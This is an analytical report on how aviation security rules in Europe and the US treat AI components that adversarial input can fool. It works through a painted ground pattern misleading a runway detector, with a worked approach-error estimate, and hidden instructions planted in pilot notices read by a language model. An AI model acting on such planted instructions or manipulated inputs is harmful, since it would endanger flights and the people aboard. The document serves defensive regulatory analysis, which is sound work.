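The companion volume on methods is still at revision A. In 2025 the committee dropped a smaller set of corrections in favour of a full revision B, which the agenda for a mid-2026 meeting lists as under way (RTCA, 2026). In July 2026 EUROCAE published answers to common questions about using the new process document with the old methods document. The standards that AMC 20-42 recognised were still the A editions when Papageorgiou (2026) announced these answers on EASA's website in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. EASA was revising AMC 20-42 in 2025 but had set no release date.

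The United States still has no general rule. EASA has had one for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, since 2020. The FAA proposed its equivalent, section 25.1319, in August 2024. An FAA official told the standards committee in June 2025 that it was on track for publication in January 2026, but GAO still described it as a proposal in July 2026.

Meanwhile the FAA uses special conditions, which are rules for one particular design. It issues them when its general regulations lack adequate standards for a novel feature, and it has applied them to aircraft security since the Boeing 787. It issued 68 on this subject from 2013 to 2022, each taking about 170 hours of the agency's time. One of the latest appeared in the Federal Register on 1 June 2026, as FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for the Boeing 757-200. Honeywell wants to connect that aircraft's previously isolated electronics to outside networks.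 The conditions require it to:

- protect the aeroplane's electronic systems from access by unauthorised outside sources, including access that maintenance work makes possible;
- identify and assess security threats, and protect the aeroplane from all adverse effects on safety, functionality and continued airworthiness;
- give operators procedures for keeping the protections working, including after later modifications.

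The US Department of Transportation also lists special conditions for a Honeywell modification to the Dassault Falcon 900EX, which concern access from inside the aeroplane.

According to GAO, the applicant proposes how it will comply and gives the FAA a risk assessment. FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the applicant must mitigate any risks to the FAA's satisfaction before it certifies the aircraft. Much of this is open to negotiation, and an applicant with an AI component would need to raise the component's vulnerability to adversarial input early.

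### How a vulnerable product can pass

Under section 4(b) of AMC 20-42, once the applicant has identified any necessary mitigation, the assessment should show that the product's systems either have "no identifiable vulnerabilities" or have only vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit to create a hazard or failure with an unacceptable effect.

A component with an irreducible weakness cannot meet EASA's requirement to have no "identifiable" vulnerabilities, because any competent tester with time and a copy of the component can find an input that triggers the weakness. This is true even if the applicant's engineers know only of a general weakness and have not yet identified a particular image or sentence that triggers it.

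The alternative is more promising because it allows the vulnerability to remain. EASA judges the effect an attacker could still achieve through it once mitigations are in place. The wording refers to the product's systems, so the applicant may count protection outside the vulnerable part. A neural network that an attacker can fool at will could therefore pass if the rest of the system kept its wrong answers from doing unacceptable harm.

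How much the applicant must prove depends on how "cannot" is read. The reading that fits the document better allows an attack to remain possible if it is hard enough for the severity of its effect. A literal reading would require that no attack could produce an unacceptable effect, however much skill and time the attacker had. But the rest of the guidance is about residual risk, which EASA defines partly by how difficult an attack is, and EASA would hardly ask applicants to judge the level of threat if only impossibility counted.

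An applicant with an AI component should still aim to meet the literal reading for the network itself. The risk-based reading would let the applicant count the difficulty of fooling the network as a defense, but nobody can guarantee that difficulty. It is safer to assume that fooling the network takes no effort and to claim difficulty only for defeating the conventional protections around it.

The sentence is also grammatically ambiguous, because the phrase about an unacceptable effect might apply only to failures. On that reading, it must be impossible for anyone to create a hazard of any size. This reading is unlikely, because EASA says that a risk may be acceptable in one context and unacceptable in another. An attack that causes only a little extra work for the crew should therefore be able to pass.

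The FAA's proposal also leaves room for insecure components. It would require applicants to mitigate security risks "as necessary for safety", and the agency acknowledges that the rule requires protection only for vulnerabilities that could affect the aeroplane's safety. For example, the airworthiness rules do not cover an insecure credit-card reader in the cabin unless it can affect a system that matters for safety. The special conditions for the 757 are worded more strictly, since they call for protection from "all adverse impacts". But they require Honeywell to protect the aeroplane, which can be shielded from a component that remains easy to fool.

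EASA's paragraph does not require every component to resist attack. However, it does not mention AI, and guidance written for AI may add further requirements.

### Which attacks the rules cover

These rules apply to "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". RTCA and the FAA define this as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because of human action resulting from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction of information or aircraft system interfaces. It includes malicious software and the effects of outside systems on the aircraft, and RTCA's 2018 text adds forged data. Both definitions exclude physical attacks. RTCA also excludes electromagnetic disturbance, and the FAA excludes electromagnetic jamming.

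The authors of this definition were thinking of people who break into computers, and it fits adversarial input awkwardly.

Someone could paint a pattern on the ground beside a runway to mislead the detector in Example A. The act is deliberate, and the painter's distance from the aircraft does not by itself exclude it from the definition, since a person can also send forged data from a distance. One could argue that the camera is an interface and that showing it a picture designed to corrupt the result is an unauthorised use of it.

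The opposing argument is stronger, and on the present wording the painted pattern most likely falls outside the definition. The paint changes the scene and the camera records that scene accurately, so nobody has gained access to a system or altered any data in it. The exclusion of physical attacks also supports this, though the FAA uses the term inconsistently. One footnote describes the excluded physical threats as people who get access to the aircraft and cut wires or contaminate fuel, which would not cover the painter. Another gives jamming as an example of a physical attack, and a jammer, like the painter, can work from a distance.

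If so, the security rule does not require an applicant to assess the pattern, and the FAA's ordinary safety analysis does not cover it either, because that analysis excludes sabotage. RTCA refers readers to Annex 17 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which deals with aviation security, for physical attacks. But airport guards cannot affect how a detector on the aircraft classifies a field outside the airport fence.

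A regulator could close this gap with a special condition, because a neural network that steers an airliner using camera images is a novel feature for which the existing rules lack adequate standards. The condition could require applicants to treat scenes arranged by an attacker as threats and assess them by the usual method. An explicit requirement would be better than relying on every applicant to interpret "electronic" broadly enough to cover such scenes.

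False notices to pilots, the threat in Example B, are harder to classify because they can arise in several ways. If someone breaks into the publisher's computer and alters a notice, the definition covers it as unauthorised modification of information. If an employee with permission to publish notices deliberately writes a false one, the access is authorised, but the use probably is not. The definition should also cover this case, although a lawyer for the applicant could dispute that.

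An outsider could also trick an honest employee into publishing the false notice, or get a hidden instruction into wording that the employee copies in good faith. The employee has permission to publish, the message travels through the proper channel, and its digital signature is valid. Calling the notice "forged data" would stretch the term, since it comes from the publisher. This case probably falls outside the definition, even though the model receives the same words as it would after a break-in.

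The 2014 edition of the methods standard, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations*, stated the boundary more explicitly. It excluded communication, navigation and surveillance services managed by national agencies, and the security of airports, airlines and air traffic service providers. The scope statement of the 2018 edition no longer lists these exclusions, and it mentions forged data, which makes the aircraft designer responsible for addressing at least some false messages. At the June 2025 meeting, one participant still complained that the committee's documents did not deal adequately with databases, through which outside information can also reach an aircraft's systems.

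The word "unauthorised" is too narrow for a component that reads text. It suits conventional equipment, where the designer can often keep attackers out by checking who sent a message, but a language model can go wrong because of what a message contains, whoever sent it. To cover Example B properly, a regulator would ask the applicant to assess harmful content from every source the model reads, including authorised ones.

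### Assessing the runway detector

Suppose a regulator has imposed a special condition of this kind on Example A, and nothing in the design yet catches a wrong answer from the detector.

The security environment includes the ground around every runway where the aircraft may land, which airport staff control only in part and the applicant does not control at all. The applicant must also assume that an attacker can obtain a copy of the detector, or of a similar one, and practise attacks on it.

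The main asset is the calculated position, because the autopilot steers by it. One attack path leads through a maintenance laptop to the network's stored weights, and signed software can protect that path in the usual way. The other leads from an object on the ground through the lens and the network to the calculated position, and no step along it requires a password or signature.

The safety consequence depends on what the attacker makes the detector do. The grades below are plausible ones for this invented system.

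| Result of the attack | Effect on the flight | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds no runway | The crew take over or break off the approach | Minor or major |
| The detector misplaces the runway and the crew notice late | The crew must correct the path close to the ground | Major or hazardous |
| The detector misplaces the runway and nobody notices | The aircraft lands short of the runway or beside it | Catastrophic |

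A modest error is enough for the last of these. Airliners usually descend at about 3 degrees towards a point some 300 metres beyond the near end of the runway. If the detector places the runway 400 metres too close, the autopilot will aim for a point 100 metres short of it, and the aircraft will be about 21 metres too low throughout the approach. Pilots may notice this in good light, but an attacker can wait for poor visibility, such as on a hazy evening.

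The level of threat is harder to judge. The attacker needs paint or a large sheet, somewhere to put it, and a pattern that keeps working as the aircraft approaches and the distance, angle and light change. Those changes are a real obstacle. An assessor should also give some weight to Durand and colleagues' doubts about airport-scale attacks.

But most of the difficulty lies in designing the pattern, and the attacker can spend months on that without risking detection. A pattern that works once may also work at other airports and on every aircraft with the same detector. The only technical obstacle on this path is the network's resistance to such patterns, and the applicant has no guarantee of that resistance for objects on the ground. A cautious assessor would rate the attack as feasible for a capable person and give the applicant no credit for the network's resistance.

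Under any reasonable reading of EASA's guidance, a feasible attack with a catastrophic effect is unacceptable on a large aeroplane, and even one with a major effect may be unacceptable. The design also fails section 4(b), because an attacker can exploit an identifiable vulnerability to cause a crash. The design therefore requires mitigation.

The applicant could try to make the attack harder. Further training might help, but nobody can guarantee how much it would help against a new pattern. Asking airports to inspect the ground would mean relying on hundreds of organisations that the applicant does not supervise, and a pattern could cause harm between inspections. The applicant can do more to reduce the severity of the effect, by adding protection that the same pattern cannot defeat. That protection has to stop a wrong position from steering the aircraft into the ground, even when the network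 outputs that position with full confidence.

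## Spoofable signals that aviation already accepts

Airliners already carry equipment that an attacker can cause to report a wrong position as valid. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from radio signals, and an attacker with a stronger transmitter can feed it false signals, which is called spoofing. Jamming only drowns the real signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position instead of reporting a false one.

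Regulators certified these receivers, and aircraft kept flying with them after spoofing became common. An applicant could ask regulators to treat an AI component the same way.

### Why the signals are easy to forge

Most airliners use GPS, the American satellite system. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit, and the receiver calculates its position from how long the signals took to arrive. Clausnitzer's FAA presentation, *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (2024), explains that civil signals are vulnerable because they are extremely weak, follow open public standards, and carry no encryption or authentication. Most receivers therefore use whatever signals arrive without checking that they are genuine.

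Satellites could sign their data digitally, and Europe's Galileo system has begun to do so. But checking the signatures on aircraft would require new standards, new certified receivers and a refit of the world's fleet. According to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), receivers that use more satellite systems and frequencies would help only briefly, because spoofers would soon imitate those signals too. OPSGROUP is an association for people who run international flights, and 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials took part in the workgroup.

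The instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to a runway with radio beams from the ground. The receiver compares two tones, one stronger on each side of the correct path, and shows how far the aircraft is from the line where they are equally strong. The design dates from the 1940s, and its guidance signal carries no data that could be cryptographically signed. In 2019, researchers at Northeastern University showed in a flight simulator that forged beams could make an autopilot land the aircraft 18 to more than 50 metres to one side. A secure replacement would need new equipment at every ILS runway and on every aircraft that lands there.

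Aircraft using ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) broadcast their own positions to controllers and other aircraft. The messages are not encrypted or signed, so a person on the ground can broadcast a position for an aircraft that does not exist. A message has only 112 bits, too few for a modern digital signature, and a new format would need international agreement. Text messages between controllers and pilots also have weak authentication, and GAO warns that an attacker could send a crew a false cancellation of their clearance.

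### How the aircraft gained approval anyway

EASA holds that aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, though with less resilience. An inertial reference system calculates the aircraft's position from a known starting point by measuring its movements. The calculated position drifts slowly, but the system needs no outside signal. Ground beacons give distance (DME) or direction (VOR), and controllers can track the aircraft on radar and tell the crew where to steer.

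Pilots flying an ILS approach compare their altitude with the charted altitude at a set distance from the runway. Controllers can compare ADS-B positions with radar, and onboard collision-avoidance systems exchange signals directly with nearby aircraft.

GPS receivers also check for faulty satellites. They usually pick up more satellites than they need, so they can recalculate the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If the remaining signals agree much better when one satellite is left out, that satellite is probably faulty. This works well against a single bad satellite, but a spoofer who forges all the signals can make them agree with one another and pass the check.

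These protections were a response to faults and outages, and the security standards did not cover spoofing of these signals either. The 2014 edition of RTCA's methods document listed GPS and ADS-B among the services it did not address.

### Spoofing becomes common

In September 2023, OPSGROUP received about 20 reports of spoofing over northern Iraq. Some crews could no longer navigate by themselves and needed headings from controllers. Military units were mostly sending the false signals to divert drones, and airliners picked them up too.

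Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day by January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. OPSGROUP counted 41,000 affected flights in the month to 15 August. These figures are estimates from ADS-B data, which do not reveal every case.

Later counts measure other things, so they do not form a single trend:

- **Signal losses.** IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. A loss usually points to jamming, and IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing.
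- **Jamming and spoofing together.** The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 incidents in 2024.
- **Reported spoofing.** RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, gives EASA's count for 2025 as about 6,000 incidents, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 820 a day.

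The FAA would struggle to produce a comparable figure. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) found that the agency lacks tools to detect spoofing as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it. GAO attributes more than 230 delayed departures around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing.

EASA (2026) still listed 49 affected regions of airspace for the 30 days to 25 November 2026, with signs of spoofing in ten.

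### Wrong clocks and false terrain warnings

A spoofed receiver passes on a false time as well as a false position. Aircraft clocks take their time from GPS, and crews saw them jump into the past or well into the future. Some ground systems reject text messages with the wrong time, so crews had to go back to voice radio.

OPSGROUP's greatest safety concern was the terrain warning system, which warns pilots to pull up when they are about to hit the ground. The enhanced version compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a terrain map. Spoofing corrupts the GPS altitude it uses, and can cause false warnings much later in the flight. Some crews responded by climbing suddenly into airspace where controllers did not expect them. Others may learn to ignore the warnings, including real ones. One control centre received 2,021 reports of GPS interference in the first seven months of 2024, including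 382 aircraft that needed headings, 36 terrain warnings and 8 uncoordinated climbs.

A receiver can also appear to recover when it has not. It stores each satellite's orbit with an expiry time, and a spoofer that broadcasts a time several hours ahead can leave the receiver with false orbits that seem current. Once the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, the receiver picks up real satellites and the position looks right. An hour or more later, satellites whose stored orbits are false rise above the horizon, and the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits and calculates a wrong position again. OPSGROUP thinks this could explain the erratic position data from a Delhi to Newark flight that encountered spoofing early in its journey on 1 August 2024.

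### What held and what failed

The table follows OPSGROUP's account of each system.

| Protection | Source of its information | Result under spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained inertial system | Onboard motion sensors | Unaffected, unless the crew had set its starting point from a spoofed position |
| Newer hybrid inertial system | Motion sensors corrected by GPS | The combined position could fail; a separate, purely inertial one remained sound |
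| Ground beacons | Ground transmitters | The flight computer could reject them as too far away |
| Basic terrain warning | Radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground | Unaffected |
| Enhanced terrain warning | GPS and a terrain map | False warnings |
| Guidance from controllers | Mainly ground radar | Worked, at the cost of a heavier workload |
| Collision avoidance | Direct exchange with nearby aircraft | Normal functions unaffected at close range |
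| ADS-B | GPS alone | Could broadcast a false position |

The flight computer rejected good ground beacons even though nobody had forged their signals. It decided which beacons could be in range by comparing a stored list of their locations with the aircraft's position, which was false. A diagram of the aircraft would have shown the beacons and GPS as two separate sources, even though the computer's choice of beacons depended on the GPS position.

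OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential systems that use GPS, and crews had no easy way to isolate the receiver from them. Many pilots believed that deselecting GPS in the flight computer switched off the receiver and protected the terrain warnings, but it does neither.

### How regulators and manufacturers responded

EASA first published a safety bulletin on interference with satellite navigation in March 2022 and issued its fourth revision in July 2026. EASA asks ground services to keep ILS and the beacons running, airlines to train crews to recognise spoofing, and manufacturers to assess the cumulative effects of spoofing on their products. The latest revision also gives pilots and controllers standard phrases for reporting spoofing. IATA wants controllers to have an automatic warning when an aircraft descends too low, based on the aircraft's reported pressure altitude, which does not depend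 on satellites.

*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records the symptoms of interference on aircraft in service and where they occurred. The European Space Agency is developing a cockpit warning called JASPER, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in September 2026 that the FAA had not completed its assessments of these risks. The FAA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

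These measures help people notice a false position and give them another way to navigate, but none of them makes the signal harder to forge.

### Does the precedent extend to AI?

The argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators accept aircraft that rely on signals an attacker can forge, although nobody can secure those signals soon.
2. This is acceptable because the rest of the aircraft limits the harm.
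3. A fooled AI component resembles a spoofed receiver in the respects that matter.
4. Regulators should therefore accept a foolable AI component if the rest of the aircraft limits the harm.

Regulators accept such aircraft, but they probably never weighed deliberate forgery when approving them. OPSGROUP notes that experts had known about the weakness for a decade or more, yet the receivers' own checks were designed to detect faulty satellites. By the time spoofing became common, regulators had to either tolerate it or ground much of the world's fleet. A regulator considering a new AI component is under no such pressure, since refusing it would only forgo the component's benefits. Digital signatures are also a partial fix for satellite signals, though they are arriving slowly. Nobody has an equivalent for neural networks, so a regulator cannot treat their weakness as temporary.

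The evidence that the aircraft limits the harm is also weaker than the number of flights suggests. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft, and CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the air traffic control industry, likewise describes airliners as affected but not directly targeted. Much of the spoofing was easy to notice because it moved the aircraft's apparent position to an airport in another country. Someone trying to crash an airliner would more likely shift the position slightly, during an approach in poor visibility. Tens of thousands of safe landings are good evidence that aircraft can cope with spoofing not aimed at them, but little evidence that they could cope with a deliberate attack.

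GPS jamming may have harmed bystanders. According to FlightSafety, a pilot-training company, a small King Air crashed fatally near Ruidoso, New Mexico, in May 2026 while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Investigators have not established whether the jamming contributed.

The third premise is the most disputed. A spoofed receiver gives a wrong position, speed or time, and engineers can ask in advance what happens if it does. A fooled model may be wrong in ways nobody listed. The notice reader in Example B could invent a restriction, omit a real one, or recommend a bad route with a convincing explanation. An omission is particularly hard to catch because there is no wrong value to check.

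One reply, in line with the consultants' study for EASA, is that only the effect at the output matters, whether a false position came from a forged signal or a painted field. The position that the runway detector in Example A gives the autopilot can be wrong in any direction, late or missing. Engineers can analyze those errors without knowing which pattern on the ground would cause them.

This reply is right about the runway detector, as long as engineers know everything that uses its output. GPS's possible outputs were simple and familiar, but the false values spread through so many systems that crews had to guess which ones they could still trust. An applicant would have to trace every use of the detector's position output, including to check other instruments.

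The reply fails for the notice reader as long as the model writes free text, because engineers cannot list every harmful proposal. It would work much better if the model could only choose among routes that conventional software had already checked against reliable data.

The precedent therefore supports approving the runway detector only if the aircraft has another source of position that the attacker's pattern cannot affect and that is available during the attack. A camera is attractive partly as a backup for satellite navigation, but near a conflict zone the satellite position may already be false, so an attacker would need to fool only the camera. According to *Experiences with GNSS interference* (2026), authorities will also decommission the basic category of ground-based ILS or reduce it to a minimum emergency network. An applicant who relies on ILS to catch the detector's mistakes would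 need to show that the airports in question will still have it.

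## What rules for AI require, and whether a known weakness can pass

AMC 20-42, EASA's security guidance, lets a vulnerability stay in an aircraft if nobody can use it to cause an unacceptable effect. EASA wrote it for aircraft electronics in general. Regulators and standards bodies have since drafted rules specifically for AI, and a stricter rule could prohibit vulnerabilities that AMC 20-42 allows.

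No rule written for AI so far requires a component to be immune to adversarial input, and some of the drafters say nobody can achieve that. A more general European law on digital products would bar a component with a known weakness if a court read it literally, but that law does not apply to certified aircraft equipment. The bigger obstacle in aviation is a planned limit on how critical a job AI may do.

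### What EASA expects of machine learning

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Before making a rule, EASA uses concept papers to tell applicants what it expects to require. Concept papers are not binding by themselves, but EASA already applies its first two to certification projects through special conditions. One use case in Issue 02, a visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean, closely resembles Example A.

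The paper has three objectives on security:

- **IS-01.** The applicant identifies the security risks that affect safety, including threats that arise only because the system uses machine learning.
- **IS-02.** The applicant documents how it will mitigate those risks.
- **IS-03.** The applicant verifies that the protective measures work well enough to bring the risks down to an acceptable level.

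EASA suggests three kinds of attack to consider under IS-01. Evasion is its name for adversarial examples. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. In an "oracle" attack, someone feeds the model many carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack.

None of the objectives requires the applicant to eliminate the weakness. As with any other equipment, the applicant assesses, mitigates and reassesses the risk until what remains is acceptable. EASA says it expects no more because researchers are still studying the security of AI, and no generally recognised protection has been "proved to be effective in all cases". An AI component's protection may therefore lose effectiveness faster than that of ordinary aviation equipment. EASA's answer is to design the surrounding system to be resilient and capable of "failing safely and securely" when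 someone attacks it in an unforeseen way.

A component with a known, permanent weakness can pass under Issue 02 if the system around it fails safely, though there are some catches.

An applicant has to secure the model itself as well as build good containment around it. Under IS-02, EASA expects security controls specific to machine learning in addition to the conventional ones, and refers applicants to a list from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For the runway detector, these might include training on images altered to fool it. The applicant would have to apply such controls even though they don't guarantee that the model will resist attack.

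Containment also cannot replace the analysis of attacks. The concept paper has a separate part, "AI safety risk mitigation", for cases where an applicant cannot fully explain a model or fully assure how it learned. EASA notes that this part is not meant to compensate for gaps in the security assessment. This suggests that an applicant with an excellent monitor must still work through IS-01 to IS-03, and should present the monitor there as a mitigation.

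EASA also describes evasion too narrowly, as finding small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output. A painted field is not a small change. IS-01 covers every security risk that affects safety, so its scope is not limited to the listed attacks. But EASA bases this part of the paper on the same concept of unauthorised electronic interaction as AMC 20-42, and that concept fits a painted field badly. An applicant who considered only the named attacks could finish the assessment without examining the most obvious attack on Example A.

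A different objective applies to Example B. EASA regards AI systems that could create overreliance as unacceptable in aviation. Relying on a system is acceptable as long as the user can still oversee it, and EASA wants tests to verify this. If the applicant's main protection is that pilots check each proposed route, it will have to test pilots doing so. Those tests should include proposals produced by a successful attack, because a pilot who catches obvious mistakes may still miss a persuasive one.

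### Advanced automation and the first proposed rules

Issue 02 covers only machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and a higher level of automation. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority people hand over to them. An EASA (2026) paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities describes the levels roughly as follows.

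| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to take in information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with limited human intervention or none |

The levels have little to do with how exposed a component is to attackers. The notice reader in Example B belongs at Level 1 because it only advises, but anyone who can get a sentence into a notice can attack it. A Level 3 system whose sensors no outsider can reach would be much harder to fool. However, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA wants full safety, security and ethics assessments for every application, and adjusts only the rest of the work to the level and the stakes.

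According to the same post, the guidance now covers large language models, and an applicant may even use an off-the-shelf one under strict limits on criticality. For Level 3, the post also describes an independent "operational oversight system" that may stand in for the human monitor. This system could also help catch a fooled component, provided the attacker's input cannot mislead the oversight system too.

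EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims for bounded uncertainty instead. Part of the bound is the operational design domain, a precise list of the conditions the AI must handle. For a runway detector, these might be certain distances, angles and kinds of weather. The list helps with fog, because the aircraft can stop using the detector when visibility falls below the stated minimum. But it gives little protection against an attacker, who can lay out a pattern that makes the detector wrong even when every listed condition is met, on a clear day, at an approved airport and on a normal approach path.

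Another proposal would let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall (a "net safety benefit"), though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This is reasonable for accidents, because a detector that prevents ten bad landings for every one it causes is worth having. But that ratio comes from ordinary operations, and an attacker can change it at will, so a regulator should not let the benefit reduce the work on security.

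Proposed Issue 03 is still guidance. The first proposed rules are in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says the proposal deliberately limits the criticality of AI systems initially and does not let safety-related AI keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change.

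The limit on criticality rules out the detector in Example A as first described, because the detector is in the top grade and any limit must exclude at least that grade. The applicant would have to redesign the system so that other parts stop the network from contributing to a catastrophe, and then persuade EASA to accept a lower level for the network on that basis. Even a detector that nobody could fool would face the same limit, because EASA bases the limit on the general immaturity of the technology.

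The ban on learning in service stops an attacker from gradually corrupting a model through the inputs it receives in flight. It doesn't protect against patterns that already fool the model as delivered, and it delays the fix, because a retrained model has to go through the change process before any aircraft can use it.

None of this is in force yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will then adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. In 2024, EASA was aiming to implement Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

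The first approvals are likely to be for simpler products. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. These are also a sensible start for security, because an attacker who silences an overrun warning leaves the crew no worse off than they would be without the system. A false warning is worse, and spoofed terrain warnings have caused pilots to climb suddenly, but the crew remain in control.

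### An industry standard that is still a draft

Applicants also need a detailed method. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning, as a standard numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with a new target of 31 December, according to a reference in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

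In the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), specialists from Boeing, GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman complained that the committee was addressing unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. They wanted the first issue to include security guidance. Without it, they argued, applicants might have no way to show that a product met the security rules, and regulators could not approve a product without that evidence. Applicants who don't know what evidence will be enough may spend years producing the wrong kind.

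EASA has addressed part of the complaint. Issue 02 appeared a month later with IS-01 to IS-03, so applicants in Europe know what they must show. They have less guidance on how to show it. EASA gives examples of attacks and points to ENISA's list of controls, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk to the rules for each product. The association made its request to the standards committee, and that request remains unmet until the committee publishes its first issue.

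The complaint is itself incomplete, because it hardly covers attacks that change a model's input and leave the model alone. Most of the attacks it describes involve tampering with training data, stealing a model to study it, or creating conditions in which the system never uses the model. Guidance that dealt only with those attacks would protect a model better during development than in flight.

Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a stated property, may fill some of the gap. Dmitrii Kirov of the avionics company Collins Aerospace expects them to play a large role in certifying machine learning (Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, the summary of a 2026 conference talk). With adversarial input, the property is hard to state. Engineers can specify that small changes in brightness must not move the runway's estimated position by more than a metre,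 but nobody has described, in a form a computer can check, what every possible object beside a runway looks like.

The United States has a plan but no rule. The association found that the draft of the FAA's roadmap for AI did not specifically address cybersecurity. Under the draft, the FAA would start with low-risk uses and suggest that designers consider how the AI might fail and protect against that. The finished plan, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, came out later in 2024 and separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning, much as EASA does. Such a plan neither forbids a component that can be fooled nor explains how to get one approved, so for now an American applicant would have to negotiate special conditions.

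### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, the most important text is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient when outsiders exploit a weakness to change what they do or produce. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks, which the article says include adversarial examples. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

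A law that required immunity would need only the word "prevent", since the other verbs make sense only if some attacks succeed. "Resolve" is hard to apply to a permanent weakness, because a provider can resolve a particular attack by retraining the model on it but cannot resolve the underlying problem. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, so the Act assumes that some risk will remain.

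The standard that would spell out what these words require in practice is also still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it in January 2027. If the EU then lists it in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers.

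The standard's drafters write that AI-specific security risks "cannot be fully eliminated" and that the standard offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. The drafters define a "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack, which is close to what this reference calls containment. Providers must also test their systems against adversarial attacks, state what they assume the attacker knows, and set acceptance criteria.

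CEN-CENELEC's draft therefore allows a known weakness to pass, and it is less clear what the draft would reject. It defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. Nobody can measure the probability of a deliberate attack, but the draft allows a judgement in words instead of a number, so a provider could judge an attack unlikely, document that judgement and proceed. The question used in aviation, how difficult the attack would be, is harder for a provider to answer in its own favour because a tester can try the attack.

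Under the original Act, the duties for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to amendments on 29 June 2026. These postpone the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

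An aircraft manufacturer does not have to meet Article 15 directly on any of these dates, because the Act leaves aviation to its own regulators and very little of it applies there as it stands. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that the EU must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it makes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so EASA has some freedom in how it translates them into aviation rules.

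It would be worth keeping Article 15's wording in an aviation rule, because it covers the painted field, which the aviation security rules probably miss. Article 15 applies when an outsider changes the system's output by exploiting a weakness, and it mentions inputs designed to cause a mistake. An aviation rule with the same wording would require the applicant to assess the painted field, so no special condition would be needed.

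### Laws about known vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. One of them requires manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which seems to rule out any component with a weakness that cannot be fixed.

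Developers who build with language models know about prompt injection, and attackers exploit it. Read literally, the Act would bar nearly every product that lets a language model read outside text from the European market. Legislators probably did not intend this, and the text gives manufacturers several ways to avoid this result. The duty applies on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment. The Act also defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. If the rest of the product stops a manipulated model from doing anything that matters, the manufacturer can argue that nobody can use the weakness effectively. The manufacturer could also argue that "known" refers to specific, recorded flaws, such as a fault in version 3.2 of a program, rather than to a general property of a technology.

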